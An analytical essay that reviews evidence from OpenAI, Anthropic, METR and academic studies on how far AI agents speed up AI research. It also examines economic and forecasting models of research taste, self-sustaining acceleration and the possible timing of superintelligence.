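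If every agent-workday were as good as a human one, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour. With experiment compute unchanged, the throughput formula from the previous section gives a speedup of 1.6 times if labour is a poor substitute for compute (*ρ* = −1), and 1.9 times at the AI Futures model's median estimate (*ρ* = −0.155). OpenAI also expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity.

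OpenAI had another AI system classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given the agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The published figures don't separate brief corrections from rescues.

OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Doing so is reasonable for measuring success, but it probably excludes many of the open-ended tasks where judgement matters most.

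In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. Overall performance can look flat even as agents improve, if researchers give them harder work. For example, if success rises from 80% to 85% on short tasks and from 50% to 60% on long tasks, but long tasks grow from 20% to 60% of the total, overall success falls from 74% to 70%. OpenAI's breakdown by difficulty avoids this problem, but it relies on estimates of how long each task would take a person. Neither way of reading the data shows a sudden jump in research ability.

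OpenAI sorted its agents' text output by stage of research and found that only a tiny share was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. Owen's interviewees likewise called planning vital but described spending little time on it. OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities is better evidence.

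The agents have removed some ordinary delays at OpenAI. They are good at troubleshooting the company's research systems, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because attendance fell. Each active experimenter also ran more experiments in August than in any earlier month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power grew over the same period, though, so the agents don't account for all of the increase.

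An interruption in August suggests that chips were still scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved chips to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, although the figures don't show how valuable those experiments were.

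### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic publishes a more direct measure of who does the work, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3, "collaborates", as AI doing large portions of a task under close direction, and AL4, "leads", as AI completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

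In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the bottom of the hierarchy. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

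Anthropic's model graded its own contribution, and the copy doing the grading may share blind spots with the copy it graded. Work records may also omit conversations in which a researcher changed a project's direction. Because the scale has discrete levels, a small improvement could have raised many tasks to AL4 at once if they were just below it in February. I trust the direction of the change much more than its speed.

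A person still sets the task at AL4. Claude could lead all of the coding, debugging and routine analysis in a project whose main idea came from someone else. METR, which later examined Anthropic's research from the inside, concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

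### Whether Anthropic's research has sped up

A company can automate a quarter of its tasks without making progress much faster. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI, though some acceleration was still likely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

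From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

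METR's twofold figure is compatible with Anthropic's September finding because AI isn't responsible for all of the acceleration. METR attributes about 80% of it to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, Anthropic would have reached a pace of 1.2 without AI. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2), which is short of twofold. The same calculation gives a speedup from AI of 1.2 times at the bottom of METR's range and 2.1 times at the top. Ajeya Cotra of METR draws a stronger conclusion from the evidence, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

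The 26% of work that Claude leads can't account for a speedup of 1.7 by itself. Even if that work had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.7, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about 1.26 times as fast with AI's help. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that most of the gain comes from AI assistance and little from work that AI does alone.

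The twofold figure may exaggerate improvement in general, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders can't check whether AI caused the speedup. McCandlish defends the removal by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

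METR, which had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic's safety case, compared the company's August risk report with private data. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration of AI development, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. This was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately.

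Even if labour really did increase twelvefold, research could speed up much less. With compute unchanged, the throughput formula gives a speedup of 1.8 times at *ρ* = −1 and 3.1 times at *ρ* = −0.155, so METR's estimate is consistent with both values. At *ρ* = −1, more labour alone can at most double the pace of research. If Anthropic's research speeds up by much more than that without a matching improvement in compute or taste, *ρ* = −1 is wrong.

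METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also found no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. That finding counts against a low ceiling, but METR isn't confident in it and changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

Thomas Kwa, also at METR, argues from code output that Anthropic's researchers have become more than twice as productive. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and every result requires fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding then took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work, so both results and code would at most double. Anthropic's code output has risen roughly eightfold, which is inconsistent with those assumptions. If extra code can instead replace some of the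 other work, research output must have risen too. For example, if research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, an eightfold increase in code would raise it about 2.8 times.

Kwa's argument is weakest on the value of the extra code. A team that can build anything easily may test many more ideas without finding more good ones, as one reader objected. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa. People still have to check the code, and by mid-2026 this review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

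### Open questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger part of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, had a similar outcome.

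This suggests a failure of judgement. The agents could build and run experiments, but they also had to decide which experiments would answer the question and what conclusions the results supported. They had no score to help them notice when they had gone wrong. In TasteVal, where every solution received a score, the same model, Opus 4.8, did as well as the human experts.

Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail. If the authors accepted half of all attempts by competent human researchers, they would still reject both of two attempts a quarter of the time. Authors may also prefer the approach they took themselves. Newer models choose experiments more efficiently than Opus 4.8, so the result may already be out of date.

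### What agents can find for a given budget

METR's work on NanoGPT, by contrast, involves a problem with a clear score. NanoGPT is the basis of the public contest to train a copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible, and anyone can measure whether a change reduces the training time. The interesting question is how far an agent gets before it stops finding improvements.

Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an AI agent achieves at least as much improvement as a human given the same budget. METR explains that the budget should include the cost of running experiments as well as the cost of the AI or the person. Measuring progress during a run can be difficult, and Cunningham and colleagues had to re-check the solutions that agents reached during their NanoGPT runs.

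The measure suits a common pattern in which agents do better than people at low budgets but worse at high ones. Cunningham thinks this is true of most tasks today, though it could change. On such tasks, a single score taken after an hour's work would favor the agent, while one taken after a month could favor the human.

The net saving from an agent can be much smaller than its expenditure horizon. In the apple-picking example from the previous section, the agent could reach 40% of the possible improvements and had an expenditure horizon of 0.44 units of spending, but the most it could save was 0.09 units net.

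If the agent could reach 60% of the improvements instead, its horizon would roughly double to 0.90 and the net saving would rise to 0.33. Extending an agent's reach can therefore be more valuable than its horizon indicates. McFadyen and colleagues (2026), cited by METR, found that newer models improve mainly by completing more tasks more reliably, and less by becoming more efficient. If the same holds for AI research, the range of improvements agents can find is growing, even though each agent still runs out of improvements to find.

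The expenditure horizon has no finite value once an agent beats people at every budget. In that case, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching the same score. TasteVal makes a similar comparison using GPU-hours.

### Problems where agents beat people

In some safety research, AI agents have already outperformed the people they were compared with. Anthropic reported an experiment in weak-to-strong supervision, which means using a weak model to train a stronger one. Researchers measure how much of the gap a method closes between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would reach if trained on correct answers. If those scores are 60 and 80, the gap is 20 points. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week, equivalent to a score of about 65 in this example. AI agents closed 97%, equivalent to about 79, at a cost of about $18,000.

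Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had automated researchers look for methods to reduce ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions. The systems mitigated all ten. Twenty-eight human researchers had contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the human ideas on all seven.

The problem suited automated research because people had already named each failure, so the test of a method was whether the unwanted behaviour became less common. An agent can learn from that feedback and try again without having to decide whether a failure matters or recognise one that nobody has described.

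Chen and colleagues don't treat the seven wins out of seven as a direct comparison between AI and human researchers. Seven wins would happen by luck only once in 128 times if each comparison were a coin toss, but selecting the best of many automated methods gives an advantage even if the typical method is no better than a human idea. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 methods is expected to be 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of four 1.0 above. A human who contributes an idea may also have no chance to test and revise it, and agents gain much of their advantage from doing so.

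Automated researchers can make and test many attempts, which is a real strength, but it isn't evidence that each of their ideas is better. This distinction hardly matters to a laboratory that only wants the failures fixed.

### Limits on rate and limits on scope

The table sets out who made the main decisions in each case.

| Work | Who set the problem | Who chose the experiments | How success was judged |
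|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | OpenAI's researchers | Mostly the researchers | An OpenAI classifier, on tasks with a known outcome |
| Anthropic's model development | Anthropic's staff | Staff, with AI assistance | Benchmark scores, which METR analysed |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of two unpublished papers | The agents | The same authors |
| NanoGPT | People running a public contest | The agents | Training time |
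| Weak-to-strong supervision | Anthropic's researchers | The agents | Share of the performance gap recovered |
| Chen and colleagues | The researchers | The automated researchers | Reduction in each failure |

Anthropic is the clearest case of a limit on the rate of progress. Its staff report a twelvefold gain in productivity, but AI apparently makes the company's overall progress less than twice as fast. The speedup estimate is uncertain, and METR couldn't identify what would stop the pace from rising further. OpenAI's data are also consistent with such a limit, since its researchers had other uses ready for almost all the chips that the Astra restrictions freed.

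OpenAI's intern is limited in scope by definition, because people choose the tasks and decide what to do with the results. The two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study suggest that this limit is not just company policy, because experts rejected the outcome when agents had to make those judgements themselves. Agents faced a different limit on NanoGPT, where the problem is clear but some improvements seem out of reach on any reasonable budget.

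The two safety projects fit neither description well. The agents recovered nearly all of the gap in one and dealt with every failure in the other, so neither result shows that the agents had reached a limit. People chose the problems, but these were real research problems on which human researchers had made less progress. AI researchers may already be more useful than their imperfect judgement would suggest when a laboratory can reliably score solutions to a problem and afford to run enough attempts.

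## When better judgement would speed up its own improvement

Better judgement raises the limit on research output because each experiment yields more progress. If that progress produces an AI with still better judgement, the limit rises again without any new chips. The cycle speeds up only if judgement improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

### A loop that fades and a loop that accelerates

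Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and leaves all its research to AI. The research improves software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency lets the company train an equally capable model with half the computing power, or a better model with the same amount. The first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling needs 40% more research effort than the one before, because the company has already made the easier improvements.

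If the AI's taste never improved, the fifth doubling would take 46 months. In the table, taste improves with every doubling, and the company gets proportionally more research from its experiments.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months if taste improves 20% each time | Months if taste improves 60% each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| Third | 16.3 | 9.2 |
| Fourth | 19.1 | 8.0 |
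| Fifth | 22.2 | 7.0 |

In the middle column, better taste more than halves the time for the fifth doubling, but progress still slows. In the last column, each doubling takes an eighth less time than the one before. If that pattern continued forever, the company would complete infinitely many doublings within eight years. That is impossible, so some limit would have to end the pattern.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the second pattern self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The pattern can stop at any time, because the growth of taste and the difficulty of new ideas can both change.

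### The taste-only singularity

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes a strict version of this condition, which its developers call a taste-only singularity. It assumes that AI has automated all AI research and that from then on only its research taste improves, while its coding ability and the number of chips stay fixed. The condition is met if each doubling of research speed still takes less time than the last.

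With chips and coding fixed, the model reduces to:

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ *S*^(*m* − *β*)

*S* is software efficiency, and *m* is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of efficiency. *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^*β* times as much effort as the last. Growth accelerates when *m* is greater than *β*. In the example above, *β* is 0.49, and *m* is 0.26 in the fading sequence and 0.68 in the accelerating one.

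Two parameters determine *m*. One is how much more the best human researchers get out of an experiment than the median researcher does. The other is how fast AI moves up that human range as effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows. The developers estimated the second from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures.

Eli Lifland's median values are 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for *β*, so taste improves slightly too slowly for the doublings of research speed to get faster. Each doubling takes 2^(*β*/*m* − 1) times as long as the last, or about 20% longer. Lifland is very uncertain about these values, and the doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations.

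A modest change in one parameter reverses the median result. If the gap between top and median researchers were above about 5.3 times, rather than Lifland's 3.7, and nothing else changed, *m* would exceed *β*. At a gap of ten, which some people consider realistic, each doubling would take about 18% less time than the last. The evidence for any of these gaps is opinion, so it can't show whether *m* exceeds *β* in AI research.

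The rate at which taste improves with effective compute also strongly affects the model's forecast of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence. The developers define superintelligence as AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually every cognitive task by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Other parameters that can greatly lengthen this period include the AI's taste at the start and how much having less experiment compute slows research.

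Fast progress doesn't require a taste-only singularity. In the full model, companies keep adding chips and coding keeps improving, so many simulations reach superintelligence within a few years without one. In other simulations, the acceleration fades and AI needs much more computing power to improve further.

### Putting TasteVal's trend into the forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the guess about taste in the model with a measurement. They compared each AI model's compute multiplier on TasteVal with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before. Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points.

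| Result from 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

The probability rises so much because Kokotajlo's simulations were split almost evenly between fading and accelerating. When taste improves 1.7 times as fast, most of the simulations that faded accelerate instead.

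Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They depend on several assumptions:

- Per ECI point, taste improves as fast in research at leading companies as it does on TasteVal's small tasks.
- The rate since GPT-5.2 continues throughout the period of the forecast.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters are reasonable.

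Even the measured rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 ECI points per doubling, which includes the 8 points Kokotajlo was already using. If the rate returned to its level before GPT-5.2, taste would improve only about half as fast as he assumed, and the forecast would move in the other direction.

The first assumption requires only that the rate of improvement carry over. The forecast could be right even if Opus 5.5 is far worse than the best researchers at planning a full-scale training run, as long as its successors improve at that skill as quickly as they do on TasteVal. But full-scale runs are slow and expensive, so models will have fewer chances to learn from them. On the other hand, the multiplier for parallel compute, which matters more to companies, may grow faster than the serial one that TasteVal measures.

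The assumption about the unmeasured parts of taste is harder to defend. Suppose overall taste is the geometric mean of problem choice and experiment choice, with equal weight on each. If problem choice improved half as fast as experiment choice, taste would double every 6.1 ECI points. If problem choice didn't improve at all, taste would double every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo's original value. On the TASTE benchmark, judgement of research proposals didn't clearly improve between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, so it is plausible that problem choice is improving much more slowly than experiment choice.

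### An economic version of the condition

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar condition without modelling taste. Their loop has three links, and it sustains itself when their product is greater than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast the inputs to research grow. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a company gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The middle link therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, so each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%, doubling it every 4.5 points.

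They estimate the actual gain at about 0.09. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken nearly a twelvefold increase.

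Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineering raises total research effort by less than fourfold. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so the current figure could be higher.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that the efficiency of the whole training process improves tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold would lower the threshold to about 0.07, which the 0.09 estimate would exceed. Another estimate, that the efficiency of pre-training at the largest scale improves 2.5-fold a year, would raise the threshold to about 0.18. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is therefore tentative, as they acknowledge.

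### What experimental taste adds

In the economists' calculation, a better AI helps research only by making each unit of computing power spent on AI researchers do more work. They call the strength of this effect *γ*, and existing estimates put it at 0.15–0.3 per ECI point. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second effect, in which better taste also makes each unit of experiment compute more productive. One doubling every 4.6 points is a gain of 0.151 per point (ln 2/4.6), so the condition becomes:

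*γ* × (share of spending on AI researchers) + 0.151 × (share on experiments directed by AI) > 0.154

At 0.151, better experiments alone would almost be enough if the company spent all its money on experiments and AI directed all of them, so the AI researchers would need to contribute only a little more. The table shows how strong their effect has to be for different ways of dividing a research budget.

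| Human researchers | Experiments | AI researchers | *γ* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |
| 0% | 95% | 5% | 0.21 |
| 33% | 20% | 47% | 0.27 |
| 33% | 30% | 37% | 0.30 |
| 33% | 50% | 17% | 0.47 |

In a fully automated company, a *γ* of about 0.21 is enough to meet the condition for almost any division of the budget. If a third of the money still goes to people, the condition holds only in the upper half of the estimated range, and it fails once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A better AI doesn't increase how much human labour a salary buys, so this third of the budget adds nothing to the left side of the condition.

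A third is a realistic share, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about that much of the cost of developing AI models. Experiments that people direct don't count towards the second term either, and people were still setting the research priorities at OpenAI in September 2026. An AI company like this could have models with excellent experimental taste and still be some way from self-sustaining acceleration.

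The sum may also count some gains twice. Some AI researchers are more productive than others partly because they choose better experiments, so *γ* may already include some of the taste that TasteVal measures. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that the two don't overlap.

### Cheaper copies or better taste

The best-known argument for such a loop is about software in general. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider AI systems that can do all AI research. These systems could improve AI software without waiting for new chips, and the improved software would do even better research. Eth and Davidson argue that this feedback could outpace diminishing returns, based on evidence of how much research effort has improved algorithms in the past.

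Eth and Davidson examine two obstacles: training a new model takes months, and testing new algorithms often requires expensive experiments. They point out that better algorithms have also made training runs and experiments more efficient. A company could therefore run more experiments on the same chips as its software improved.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) builds on this work by modelling the initial speedup and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. The AI Futures developers say that Davidson and Houlden convert improvements in AI into an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel, and they think research taste is a more natural unit.

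The choice of unit matters when chips are scarce. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many copies of its AI researcher, but the copies must still share the same chips for their experiments. In the compute ceiling formula, once a team has ten times its original labour, doubling its taste adds far more output than multiplying its labour by ten again.

A company can also work on both taste and cheaper copies. Even if work on taste were slightly less productive, adding it would still help, because returns diminish more slowly when effort is spread over more kinds of improvement. Suppose cheaper copies alone would make effective AI labour grow in proportion to software efficiency, while copies that are both cheaper and better would make it grow as efficiency to the power 1.3. After five doublings of efficiency, effective labour would be 32 times its starting level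 in the first case and 91 times in the second.

Research intuition could be one of the easier parts of taste to improve in this way, because a model could train on the results of tens of thousands of experiments and then help choose the next ones. Nobody has shown how much this would improve taste as a whole.

### Where the loop could stall

Eth and Davidson's reply about cheaper experiments works only if better algorithms help small training runs as well as large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pre-training algorithms have improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest. In an extreme case, they write capability as:

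*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Beyond that point, an AI with superb research taste would keep finding better algorithms, but its company wouldn't have enough chips to use them.

This bias towards large scale may reflect what researchers were looking for. They expected to have more chips each year, so they had little reason to search for methods that work best on a fixed number. An AI working under a lasting chip shortage might search for those methods and find them. Cunningham and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

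AI may also be good at improving only some parts of model development, which would produce what they call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the cost by 50%, so progress would start quickly and then nearly stop until someone improved the other step. Some individual improvements are also limited. For example, code that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast.

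The recent trend on TasteVal could be a spurt of this kind, since the models apparently improved without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas. If progress did slow, *m* would fall just as the remaining ideas became harder to find.

Acceleration could also stay limited to work that is easy to check, such as speeding up code and raising benchmark scores. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. AI would then improve rapidly at finding better algorithms, but much more slowly at choosing research problems or doing most other jobs.

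### Matching the best researchers isn't the threshold

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that automating all AI research isn't enough to cause one, because the difficulty of finding new ideas can grow faster than the machines improve. AI could therefore match the best researchers without setting off an explosion, which depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next.

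The table shows how many times the project's average taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute in the AI Futures Model. This number must exceed 0.315 for taste alone to sustain acceleration. The calculations use Lifland's median parameters and assume that AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own.

| Stage of the AI's taste | If the best researchers have 3.7 times the median taste | If they have 10 times the median taste |
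|---|---|---|
| From the median researcher to the 90th percentile | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| From the 90th percentile to the 99.9th | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Beyond the 99.9th percentile | 0.25 | 0.44 |

With the smaller gap, the loop never becomes self-sustaining, even after the AI has surpassed nearly every human researcher. With the larger gap, it becomes self-sustaining while the best researchers still have better taste than the AI. In both cases, the AI catching up with the best researchers doesn't change whether the loop is self-sustaining.

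Other feedback loops can make the acceleration start earlier. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the next AI more capable. In the economists' model, the strengths of the loops add up, so loops with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops that run through the wider economy to be slower.

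AI could also transform research without top-level research taste or full coding automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes deliberately conservative assumptions and uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median forecast is that AI will have automated more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032 if computing power and algorithmic efficiency keep growing at current rates. In most of its simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.
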